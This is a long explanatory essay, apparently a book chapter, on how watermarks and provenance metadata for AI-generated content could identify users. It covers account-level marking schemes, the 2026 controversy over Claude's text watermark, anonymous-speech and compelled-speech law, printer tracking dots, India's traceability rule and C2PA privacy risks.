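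The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes mandates partly because of this mismatch. ITIF's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) argues that compulsory labels would not solve disinformation, deepfakes or intellectual property violations. ITIF prefers voluntary labels for all content, whether made by people or AI, together with measures against each specific harm. Voluntary labels on genuine content are less exposed to evasion because creators such as news photographers have a reason to keep labels that support their work. But such labels do not help identify the large volume of harmless AI content, whose makers have little reason to label it.

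### When evasion defeats the purpose

Evasion matters least when nobody gains much from it. A company that filters AI text from its training data can miss some without much harm, and few people would rewrite millions of pages to get past the filter. Researchers who estimate how much AI content is in circulation can treat the marked share as a minimum, though a rise in evasion could look like a fall in AI use. Everyday labels on social media can also be useful despite evasion, as long as platforms do not present unlabelled content as genuine.

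School and university work is a harder case. A watermark would deter some students, and Zhang and colleagues count making cheating less convenient as a legitimate use. However, it would mostly catch students who had not thought about detection, and a school that treated finding no watermark as proof of honest work would reward students who cheated carefully enough to avoid detection.

Attribution mandates lose most of their value against organised fraud and propaganda, because the groups responsible can evade them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that watermarks could help to identify scam messages that AI has tailored to each victim, which ordinary filters may miss because no two are alike. That would work against fraudsters who use marked services. But a group that sends thousands of messages can set up an unmarked model once and use it for all of them, and it doesn't need the best model available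 to write a convincing scam.

Evasion is most damaging to a mandate meant to identify serious criminals. The argument against key escrow applies almost unchanged, because the people investigators most want to find have the strongest reason to use an unmarked model. Occasional successes would not justify putting an account number in everyone's output. Such a mandate would mainly catch careless users of commercial services, many of whom the provider could already find in its logs, and it would make every other customer's published text traceable.

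## How a mark can identify an account, and whether outsiders can check

A provider can link its marks to customers in two ways. It can encode an account number in the mark as a hidden message, or it can give every account its own watermark key and later check which key detects the mark. The second method needs no message, so even a watermark designed to show only AI origin can identify an account.

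### Writing an account number into an image

Each extra bit doubles the number of accounts a message can distinguish, and 30 bits are enough for 1,073,741,824. In practice a provider would want more bits. If a billion customers each had a different 30-bit number, 93% of the possible numbers would be taken, and a single misread bit would usually point to the wrong person. With longer numbers, the provider can leave gaps between the ones it assigns, so that a slightly damaged number is still closest to the right one.

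*Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to trace an image to the user who generated it. The provider gives each new user a string of bits, chosen to differ as much as possible from everyone else's, and embeds it in every image that user generates. To trace an image, the provider decodes a string from it and looks for the user whose string matches best. If the best match falls below a threshold, the provider treats the image as unmarked.

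Every additional user gives an unmarked picture another chance to match somebody by accident. Suppose the provider chose the strings independently, and an unmarked picture matches any given user with probability *p*. With *s* users, the chance that it matches at least one of them is at most

1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

If each user has a 64-bit string and a match requires at least 58 bits to agree, an unmarked picture has about a 4.5 in a trillion chance of matching a given user. This assumes that the string decoded from the picture is as random as 64 coin tosses. With 100 million users, the chance that the picture matches anyone is about 1 in 2,200.

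Jiang and colleagues report nearly perfect attribution of unaltered images for a service of that size, and accuracy stayed high after JPEG compression. The method has the same weaknesses as the watermark that carries the string, so an attacker who has the decoder can still remove it. But Google's image watermark already holds 136 bits, more than twice as many as this example uses. For images, then, account-level marks depend mainly on whether a provider wants them.

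### Writing an account number into text

Text has much less room for a mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) presents a scheme for marking text, with mathematical guarantees. Its motivating example is a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if a messaging platform bans the bot, it just moves to another platform. If the language model's provider could trace the messages to the account that generated them, it could close that account.

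For a 30-bit account number, the scheme works like this:

1. The provider creates two secret keys for each position in the number, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. That makes 60 keys.
2. As the model writes, the software treats the text as a series of stretches, each long enough to hold a detectable watermark of its own. For each stretch it picks a position at random and uses the key for the customer's bit at that position.
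3. To trace a text, the provider tests it for all 60 keys. The keys that turn up spell out the account number.

Sixty tests are far fewer than one for each customer. Cohen and colleagues thought that testing a separate key for every ChatGPT user, then reportedly more than 180 million a month, would be too slow for everyday detection. Their scheme also still works as an ordinary watermark, because a single recognisable stretch is enough to show that the text came from AI. Identifying the account takes a longer text.

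The text may have to be very long. The software picks positions at random, so some repeat before others come up at all, and covering all 30 takes about 120 stretches on average. At 200 tokens per stretch, that would be 24,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 words. A provider that could tolerate a few missing bits would need less text. An earlier design by Christ and Gunn would also need less, but the evidence has to come from one unbroken passage of a single response.

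#### Customers who mix their text

Plain account numbers can also incriminate the wrong person if customers work together. Suppose Ana's number is 0110 and Ben's is 0011. They could combine passages from their chats into a document marked 0111, which might be Carol's number.

Film distributors face the same problem when reviewers splice together scenes from several marked preview copies. A fingerprinting code solves it by giving each person a much longer string. Wherever Ana's and Ben's strings agree, any mixture of the two must agree with both. Carol, who was not involved, has a string that matches the mixture in those places only by chance, so over enough positions it will almost certainly differ in some of them. The tracing program can therefore identify at least one of the collaborators, with a negligible chance of accusing an innocent customer. It cannot always identify all of them,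 since one person may have contributed the entire text.

The text needed grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of collaborators, but much more slowly with the number of customers. A service that grew from a million customers to a billion would need only about 50% more text.

The proof requires that nobody without the keys can tell watermarked text from ordinary text. Otherwise Ana and Ben might work out which stretches carry the same bit and keep only those. Kirchenbauer's green lists and Aaronson's method do not meet this condition. For watermarks like theirs, the proof applies only if the final document contains nearly everything the model wrote for the collaborators. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the scheme would still be adequate wherever people already consider such watermarks secure enough, but they have not proved it.

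### A separate key for every account

If each account has its own key, each account's text favours a different sequence of words. To trace a text, the provider runs the detector once for every key and picks the account with the highest score, if that score also passes the key's threshold.

Aremu and colleagues used this method in an experiment with 16 simulated accounts. Someone with the keys and the list matching them to accounts named the right account at least 96% of the time, for each of nine text watermarks and three image watermarks. The accounts all answered the same prompts, so differences in subject matter could not identify an account. The researchers counted it as a failure whenever no score was high enough to name one.

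Someone outside the provider could also hold the keys. If police obtained the keys and the list for a single fraud case, they could keep testing whatever appeared in public and attributing it to the same accounts, without asking again, until the provider changed its keys. Aremu and colleagues describe this capability but report no case of anyone using it. Clipper's permanent unit keys had a similar weakness.

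#### Identifying an account without the keys

The more surprising result concerns people without access to the provider's system. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on outputs labeled by source, as they would be if published under a known byline, and then tested it on new outputs.

With 16 accounts, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. After 100 examples from each account, the classifier identified the right source for 11.3% of texts marked with green lists. After 4,000 examples, it reached 73.0%, and the right account was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. For images marked with Tree-Ring, it reached 91.0%. Accuracy fell to near chance when every account shared one key or when the outputs had no watermark, so the separate keys had made the accounts identifiable.

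A rival could use this to connect an anonymous post with a company that publishes a lot of AI-written text under its own name. Most individuals are safer, because few have thousands of outputs that an observer can reliably link to them.

Some details of the experiment also made the outsider's task easier than it might be with a commercial watermark:

- The text watermark chose its favoured words from only one preceding token, which makes the pattern easier to learn than SynthID-Text's four.
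- The Tree-Ring accounts differed in the size and shape of their hidden patterns as well as in a secret number.
- Nobody edited the outputs, and no account changed its key between training and testing.

The researchers tried only these two watermarks from the outside, so the result may not apply to others. They expect watermarks that preserve the model's word probabilities to leak less, but have not tested that.

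Another test measured how well the classifier could tell whether a text came from one chosen account. It recognised all 100 of that account's texts but also wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 texts by others to the account (3.2%). At that rate, if one of 1,000 posts came from the person an observer was looking for, the classifier would flag about 33 posts, 32 of them by other people.

### From sixteen accounts to a million

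The 96% figure does not show how well a provider could search all its customers, because the researchers set each key's false-positive rate at 1%. At that rate, testing a single unmarked text against a million keys would give about 10,000 false matches.

To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the rate for each key has to satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 0.01

which gives a *p* of about 1 in 100 million. A detector can reach that rate by demanding a higher score, but a higher score takes more text. The table continues the earlier example in which 55% of the tokens in marked text are favoured ones. The last column shows the length at which the right key would pass the threshold half the time, if the keys' errors are independent.

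| Keys to test | False-positive rate for each key | Score needed, in standard deviations | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all customers | 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 540 |
| 16 | 1 in 1,600 | 3.2 | 1,040 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 3,150 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 6.7 | 4,500 |

Tracing a mark to one of a million accounts takes about six times as much text as detecting a mark made with a single shared key, but a billion accounts require only 43% more text than a million. The length of the text limits tracing more than the number of customers does.

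Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that personal watermarks are a real privacy risk for video and images but much less realistic for text, which contains too little free choice to hold a strong one. The arithmetic supports this for emails, social media posts and most chatbot answers, but less so for a 2,400-word report (about 3,150 tokens). Someone who posts often under one pseudonym is also at risk, because an investigator with the keys could add up the evidence from ten posts of 315 tokens each.

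A list of suspects also helps the investigator. With ten accounts to test, each key needs a false-positive rate of only about 1 in 1,000, which takes about 950 tokens in this example. In every case, the investigator would need more text if it were edited or predictable, and less if the watermark were stronger.

Susser and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of personal marks for surveillance could become the commercial reason to adopt watermarks, as tracking did for online advertising. This is speculation, but it explains why users might worry about a watermark even when its provider says the mark doesn't identify anyone.

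### The reaction to Claude's watermark

That worry became public in August 2026. Days after the EU's marking duty took effect, Anthropic disclosed that new Claude models would watermark their text. Nemecek and colleagues note that users could not switch the watermark off. The company's first help page did not explain the method. On 14 August, Anthropic published an explanation and said that the watermark could not be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. It also said that nothing "in the watermark, or its key" would reveal information about a user, which covers both routes to an account.

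By December, Anthropic listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The detector was in private preview, open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses.

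#### An EU rule with worldwide effect

Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with an EU law but applies it everywhere, and says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. Raschka, an AI researcher, questioned this because the software adds the mark while the model runs, without retraining. A reader told him that the AI Act covers any provider that offers its service in the EU and whose output may end up there, which is a reason for caution about text written in Chicago for a client in Paris. But OpenAI introduced a text watermark for ChatGPT in the EU, which suggests that a regional limit is possible.

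Opponents of key escrow expected other governments to copy the first demand for access. Here, one company found it simpler to apply a European rule to all its customers, so the rule spread without a demand from a second government.

#### What users objected to

One of the angriest responses was Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, by the technology writer John Gruber. He argued that a writing tool should choose words only to serve its user, and that Claude would now choose some of them for another purpose, even in a private conversation. He also argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, so a system that sometimes chooses the second-best word must make the writing worse.

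The last step assumes green lists, which Gruber described, but Anthropic says its method changes only the source of the randomness and leaves the chances of each word the same. Gruber's objection in principle is harder to answer, because the pattern serves somebody other than the user.

Daring Fireball also warned that people could no longer safely use Claude to proofread their own prose. Anthropic answers that correcting a few commas leaves too little of Claude's wording to detect. Heavier editing could leave enough, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers could put an AI mark on a release they drafted themselves by using Claude to tidy or translate it.

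Thousands of people joined the argument online. Nemecek and colleagues found two common complaints incompatible: that the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it, and that nobody could escape it. A tool advertised as able to remove it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, some users admitted that they did not want clients or teachers who expected a person's work to find out that AI had done it.

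Some customers announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of significant losses. But Anthropic's statement covers only the first days, and no outsider has the company's figures.

### Why neither side can prove its case

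Some users feared that the watermark secretly identified them, and Anthropic said it did not. The answer depends on how many keys exist and which customers get them, and that information is on Anthropic's servers.

The published SynthID-Text method carries no message. But Nemecek and colleagues explain that an operator could run the same method with a different key for each customer and identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. Nothing extra would appear in the text. A yes-or-no detector would not reveal the practice either, because it could return the same "yes" after testing one key or a million. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish a single shared key from a separate key for each customer.

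The experiment with 16 accounts suggests this claim is slightly too strong, because an outsider could tell separate keys from a shared one, at least with two research watermarks. A sceptic could therefore open several Claude accounts, give them thousands of identical prompts and see whether a classifier could tell the accounts' answers apart. If it could, and the sceptic had ruled out other differences between the accounts, there would be good reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance.

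If it could not, the sceptic would have learned little. The watermark might be harder to learn than those in the experiment, or the company might give personal keys only to certain customers, or start doing so the following week. An outside test therefore could not confirm the company's assurance, though it might show that the assurance was false.

There are two reasons to believe Anthropic, though neither is proof. Outsiders have been able to check its claims that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and Nemecek and colleagues report that those claims held up. Personal keys would also make its detector slower and less reliable on short texts, a disadvantage for a company that has to show regulators that its marks are detectable. Users had already found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training.

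#### The comparison with Clipper's secret cipher

The American government asked for similar trust in Skipjack, Clipper's classified encryption algorithm, which it let only a few outside cryptographers examine.

The public knew, however, that Clipper gave officials access, and was unsure only whether its cipher, Skipjack, contained a second, undisclosed way in. With Claude's watermark, the doubt is whether any way to identify users exists. A hidden trapdoor in Skipjack could have exposed private calls, whereas secret watermark keys for each user would make text traceable once it left the chat but would not let anyone read the chat itself.

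Anthropic is also more open about the method. Anyone can study and run the published version of SynthID-Text, as Nemecek and colleagues did. The company has to keep its keys secret, but it could say how many it uses and how it assigns them without revealing them. Nemecek and colleagues make the same point about the watermark's strength and the kinds of text on which it switches off. Publishing those settings would reveal nothing about the key, and known removal methods do not depend on them.

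In one respect, Claude's watermark is harder to check than Clipper was. Reviewers could examine a chip design that would stay the same in every device built from it, but a provider can change overnight how it assigns keys. A single inspection could soon be out of date, so an auditor would need continuing access to the company's key records. Nemecek and colleagues report that no auditor currently has any access.

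## Anonymous speech, compelled marking and government access

Users who cannot check how a provider assigns its keys have to rely on the law to limit who may trace their writing. People who object to AI marking claim a right to speak anonymously, a right not to have the government attach a statement to their speech, and a right to protection from surveillance. A mark can respect one of these rights while infringing another.

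The main threat from key escrow was surveillance. It also threatened anonymity, because officials who could read private messages would usually learn who wrote them. But it didn't add any text to a message that an ordinary recipient could read. Every AI mark attaches a statement to the output, but only the more detailed marks make it much easier to identify or watch a user.

| Policy | Speaking anonymously | Being made to attach a statement | Surveillance |
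|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Threatened, because officials could read the messages | Barely affected | Seriously threatened |
| Mark showing AI origin | Rarely affected | Affected | Affected if someone logs who checks the mark |
| Mark naming the provider or model | Affected if few people use that product | Affected | Slightly affected, because police learn which company to ask |
| Mark leading to an account | Threatened by anyone who can look up the account | Affected | Threatened |
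| Mark naming a person | Lost | Affected most | Threatened, even without the provider's records |

### Two unsigned leaflets

The American right to anonymous speech rests largely on two Supreme Court cases about leaflets. In *Talley v. California* (1960), a man's handbills called for a boycott of Los Angeles merchants who sold goods from manufacturers that, he said, denied equal job opportunities to Black, Mexican and Asian workers. A city ordinance required every handbill to show the names and addresses of the people behind it. His gave only an organisation's name, a post office box and a telephone number, and a court fined him $10.

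The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because fear of reprisal could deter people from peacefully discussing important subjects. The city argued that names would help it find people responsible for fraud and libel. But the ordinance covered every handbill, and the Court did not decide whether a narrower one would be lawful. Justice Clark, dissenting, objected that Talley had offered no evidence that identifying himself would harm him.

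In 1988, Margaret McIntyre used her home computer to write a leaflet opposing a school tax, and she left some copies unsigned. After a school official complained, Ohio fined her $100 for omitting her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law like Ohio's must be narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest. Ohio's law failed this test because it covered truthful leaflets as well as false ones, and readers would have learned little from a stranger's name. The Court again left room for a more limited rule.

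Neither case prevents a government from requiring a mark that shows only AI origin. If McIntyre had written her leaflet with a chatbot, a mark shared by all its users would not have identified her to Ohio. Utah's S 131, which requires the author's name on AI-made election material, is much more vulnerable, at least when it applies to someone acting alone. The law would be easier to defend when applied to a campaign that buys advertising. According to *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a summary by the Federal Election Commission, the Court distinguished Ohio's law from compulsory reports of campaign spending, which it had considered in 1976.

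Account numbers are a harder case because readers would not see a name, but the provider could look one up. American courts have faced a similar problem with anonymous online posts. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman wanted an internet company to identify someone who had criticised him. Delaware's Supreme Court required him first to try to notify the critic and to produce enough evidence to support a defamation claim. A law on account-level marks could include the same protection, but the protection would mean little if police had their own copy of the list linking keys to customers.

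The First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains governments, not companies. A provider that chose to put account numbers in its text would not violate the amendment, but it could challenge a law requiring it to do so.

### When a label becomes compelled speech

American courts are fairly tolerant of required statements in advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not too burdensome. The test has limits. Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025) reports that a federal court barred California from requiring a warning on cosmetics containing titanium dioxide because the warning was misleading.

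A statement that an AI system generated a picture would probably pass this test. The label "AI-generated" would be less likely to pass on a press release that a person drafted and Claude only tidied, because readers might think that no person had written it.

Political speech has stronger protection, and recent state laws on deepfakes have done badly in court. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive media about candidates near elections, and allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", challenged the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), U.S. District Judge John Mendez found that a label of that size would fill the screen in Kohls's video, and blocked most of the law. He left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings, so he did not regard every label as unlawful.

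In the U.S. District Court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839, a California deepfake law. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker". The permanent injunction covers Kohls and the other plaintiffs, according to *Free Speech Victory*, a statement from HLLI, the law institute that represented Kohls.

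That same month, Mendez struck down AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). This decision is less relevant to marking. Legal Newsline reports that he did not rule on the free-speech arguments.

Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). But O'Neil (2026) reports in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* that her ruling blocks enforcement only against one former lawmaker and his political action committee.

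These laws required visible labels on political speech and applied because of its content. California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio whatever their subject, and puts the duty on the company that provides the system. A court would therefore have less reason to suspect that the state was favouring some opinions over others. A provider or user could still argue that a hidden mark is compelled speech, and none of these rulings settles that. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) describes another dispute over required statements, a lawsuit filed in October 2026 against California's warning labels for social media.

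### People who rely on AI to write

An accurate label can still harm some people more than others. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no mark groups non-native speakers and some disabled people with users who mean to deceive.

An engineer with dyslexia might have a chatbot rewrite her reports. If her employer's detector flags them, she may have to disclose her dyslexia to explain why she used a chatbot. So even a mark that contains no personal information can pressure someone into revealing something personal. An employer can reduce this pressure by deciding what AI help it allows before it checks anyone's work.

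EU law avoids part of the problem because Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Claude's watermark also marks translations, which the Commission's guidelines exempt. Anthropic could switch off the watermark for translations, but then anyone could get unmarked English by having one chatbot write in Spanish and Claude translate the result.

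### What *Podchasov* protects

The clearest European ruling against weakening encryption concerns Telegram. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the company to help it decrypt the communications of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without creating a back door that would affect everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

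In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a Telegram user's right to private life. Russia had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users. The Court found the order disproportionate because Telegram could not weaken encryption for those six alone, so complying would have put every user at risk. The Court also objected to Russian rules that required companies to keep the content of all users' communications for six months and data about those communications for a year, and that gave the security services direct access without adequate safeguards.

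The reasoning on encryption applies directly to key escrow and is relevant to the dispute over Apple in Britain, which is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. It hardly affects AI marks, because the provider of a hosted chatbot can already see users' conversations and a watermark does not make them easier to intercept. The reasoning on storage matters more for AI. A European law would face a serious challenge under *Podchasov* if it made providers keep every user's prompts or gave police unrestricted use of a list linking keys to accounts, but not if it required only a sign of AI origin.

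### The dots that colour printers add

Governments have in the past encouraged companies to make ordinary documents traceable. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across and almost invisible on white paper, but they show up under blue light and magnification.

In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the dot pattern that Xerox's DocuColor printers add to pages. The dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated across the page. One row and one column help catch reading errors, which leaves 98 positions for data, where a dot means 1 and a gap means 0. The code gives the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing to the minute. To find the owner, investigators need a sales or service record, much as they would need a provider's customer records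 to interpret an account number in a watermark.

Xerox developed the system in the 1980s to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money. In 2004 a Secret Service specialist told *PC World* that the government used the information only when investigating crimes. That year Dutch police reportedly used printer codes to pursue a gang that forged train tickets, a use close to the system's original purpose.

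In the best-known political case, it is less clear whether the dots helped identify the source. In 2017 *The Intercept* published a leaked National Security Agency report that still carried the dots, and outsiders used them to work out when it was printed. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor. Its affidavit said that an internal audit had found that six people printed the report, and that only Winner had emailed the news outlet from her work computer. The dots could have identified the printer, but the FBI did not say that it had used them.

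No American statute is known to require the dots, so courts have had no law to strike down. The EFF used freedom-of-information requests to investigate the arrangement, and later concluded that all major manufacturers of colour laser printers probably used some form of tracking. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released software that can read several of the patterns and hide them under extra dots. People can also avoid the dots by using a black-and-white printer.

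The dots show that companies can put an identifier in almost everyone's documents for decades with little public debate. They are weaker evidence that such identifiers lead to widespread political abuse, since few uses of any kind are public and the secrecy makes it hard to know how many there have been.

### India's search for the first sender

India's 2021 rule on tracing a message's first sender, or "first originator", applies a similar idea to private conversations. It covers messaging services with more than five million registered users in India. Courts and officials may order a trace only for certain serious matters, including national security, public order, rape and child sexual abuse material, and only if less intrusive means would not work. If the message came from abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as the originator, even if they only forwarded it.

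The company does not have to reveal the content of any message. With end-to-end encryption, however, it cannot search for the message either. Engineers and officials have discussed two ways around this:

- The app attaches the originator's identity to each message, encrypted so that only the company can read it. The label stays with the message when people forward it, and the company decrypts it when it receives an order.
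- The company stores a hash of each message with the sender's account. An official who has obtained a copy from one recipient can ask who first sent a message with the same hash.

The attached label closely resembles both Clipper's access field and a watermark with an account number, and it has similar weaknesses. Someone with a modified app might attach another person's identity, and anyone who copied the text into a new message would appear to be its originator. The hash method fails if someone makes a small edit to the message. Either method would have to cover every message, because nobody knows in advance which message an official will ask about.

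WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. In April 2024 its lawyer told the court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break encryption. The rule is still in the regulations, but there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has built the capability it requires.

One attempt to use the rule shows how its purpose could expand. A court in the state of Tripura ordered WhatsApp to identify who first circulated a fake resignation letter in the name of the state's chief minister. The Tripura High Court suspended the order in 2023. A hoax about a politician is very different from child abuse or terrorism, although officials could call it a threat to public order.

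India's rule exposes people more than most AI marking laws do, because it applies to private conversations and is meant to identify a single sender. An AI law meant to do the same would have to require marks tied to individual accounts or searchable provider records.

### The filmmaker whose name travelled with her clip

Signed metadata can also expose someone without an official's order. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) explores how this could happen. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the study uses seven scenarios to examine regulatory misuse, control of the system's architecture, and poor implementation, and about thirty experts reviewed it.

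A fictional scenario that Techdirt quotes at length follows a documentary filmmaker whose foreign distributors require her to use editing software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses the CAWG identity extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the setting is in an advanced panel she has never opened and is worded for people who know the C2PA specifications.

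For most of the year this causes no trouble. Then, near the end of production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She exports it without checking the credentials, because she doesn't know there is anything to check, and her name goes out with the file.

She has not used AI, and her distributors, not a government, made her adopt C2PA. The scenario shows that an optional field can become compulsory in practice when a distributor demands the software and the software fills in the field by default. It does not predict what the EU Code or California's law will do by themselves, since neither requires the identity extension. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* answers that the system is optional, requires no sensitive information, and allows anonymous signing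 and redaction, but the filmmaker would still be exposed even if all of that were true.

A file can also identify people without naming them. In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves its name off footage from a war zone, but the file still records which software signed it. The organisation uses the same software for videos it publishes under its own name. Because so few people in the region use that software, a hostile state can work out who filmed the footage. A mark that names only a product is therefore much safer on a popular chatbot's output than on a specialist tool's.

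Checking a file can create a record too. Depending on how a company builds its checking tool, the viewer's device may contact an outside server, which can log the viewer's IP address, the time and the file. WITNESS found no requirement in the C2PA specifications to tell viewers about this or ask for their consent. California partly addresses the problem by limiting what a provider's verification tool may retain.

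The activists' scenarios are fictional, so they cannot show how often such exposures happen. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, which examines how news publishers use the standard, also warns that careless implementation could put field journalists in physical danger by revealing their identities, locations or equipment.

In *Privacy-First Transparency*, WITNESS supports the EU's requirement for more than one layer of marking but asks that marks contain no personal information by default. It also supported California's SB 1000, with a minor amendment, according to its *Our Work on AI*. Castellanos and Santos (2026), two WITNESS staff members, write in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still has no provenance record.

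### What other governments could demand

A detector that shows only that an AI produced something gives police little power over users, even if every government has access to it. A list that matches keys or content identifiers to accounts would be far more valuable, and any country with authority over the provider might demand it. The best protection is not to have such a list, which a provider can achieve by using one key for everyone and deleting its logs.

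That protection is weaker if a government can order a company to build something new, as Britain did with Apple. It is unclear whether a British notice could apply to a chatbot provider in the same way. American law is unsettled too. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

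A government that wanted names in signed metadata would need even less engineering. WITNESS warns that a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry valid credentials. In the United States, *Talley* and *McIntyre* would be serious obstacles to such a law, but many countries have no comparable protection. A government could also try to control who can verify content. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, describes a scenario from the study in which a state excludes someone from doing so because of their politics.

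Groups other than the police may also propose new uses. In October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa, a digital governance group, urged the European Commission not to use C2PA for copyright management. They argued that the standard was designed to show where content came from, and that using it for copyright could endanger privacy and anonymity. Copyright owners have reason to want a creator's name in the file, although labelling AI content does not require one.

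Governments could also benefit from one another's rules, as critics of escrow predicted. A company that built account-level marks for one large country could no longer tell the next that it lacked the capability. It might use them everywhere, as Anthropic did with its watermark for the EU. A company can refuse and leave the market, as Signal and WhatsApp have threatened to do, but leaving is costly and users have no control over the decision. Some organisations would prefer to be unable to comply. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a news agency that wants to confirm that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to tell which one.

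### The case for tracing

Anonymity also protects people who do serious harm. In 1999 someone posted an advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his photograph, claiming that he wanted an intimate relationship. The boy found out when a man wrote to suggest a meeting. The internet provider could identify the customer responsible but refused to tell the police, and the Finnish courts found no law that allowed them to order disclosure. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. It said that guarantees of free expression and confidential communication must sometimes yield to preventing crime and protecting other people.

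The same argument applies to someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself online and doesn't know who made it. If the image carries a mark that names the provider, police know which company to approach with a warrant. Without the mark, they may never identify the company.

A case from New Hampshire shows that identifying the provider can be enough to find the account behind a recording, without the recording needing to contain an account number. In January 2024 thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and identified ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, as the likely source. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Investigators also traced the calls through the telephone network to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications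 Commission fined him $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

Victims of fraud may benefit more from a warning than from tracing. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues. If the deepfakes had carried a mark showing that they were AI-generated, and the meeting software had checked for it, the warning might have prevented the payment. Including the AI user's account number in the mark would have helped only after the money was gone.

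Other remedies do not depend on finding the creator. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. WITNESS has urged Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, to presume that people have not consented to sexualised AI images of themselves. A Minnesota law targets tools for "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. It imposes strict liability, so the state does not have to prove that a company meant to cause harm. A federal appeals court is reviewing the law, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that the case may settle what state of mind the law must require.

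Removing an image does not stop its creator from making another, so victims still have good reason to want that person identified. An account number in the image would help most if the provider had deleted its logs before the victim discovered the image. But to help in those cases, the provider would have to mark every customer's images. *K.U.* does not oblige governments to require such marking. The Finnish provider already had the information, and the boy needed a law that allowed a court to order its disclosure.

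## Designs that show AI origin without identifying the user

A platform that labels images or a company that filters its training data needs to know only whether AI made the content, though a victim may need to know who made a picture. This makes attribution an easier design problem than key escrow. Police wanted escrow to read particular people's messages. Every design therefore had to preserve a way into those messages, and changes such as split keys could only make that access harder to abuse. A mark that shows only AI origin needs no information about the user, so a provider can leave that information out instead of having to guard it.

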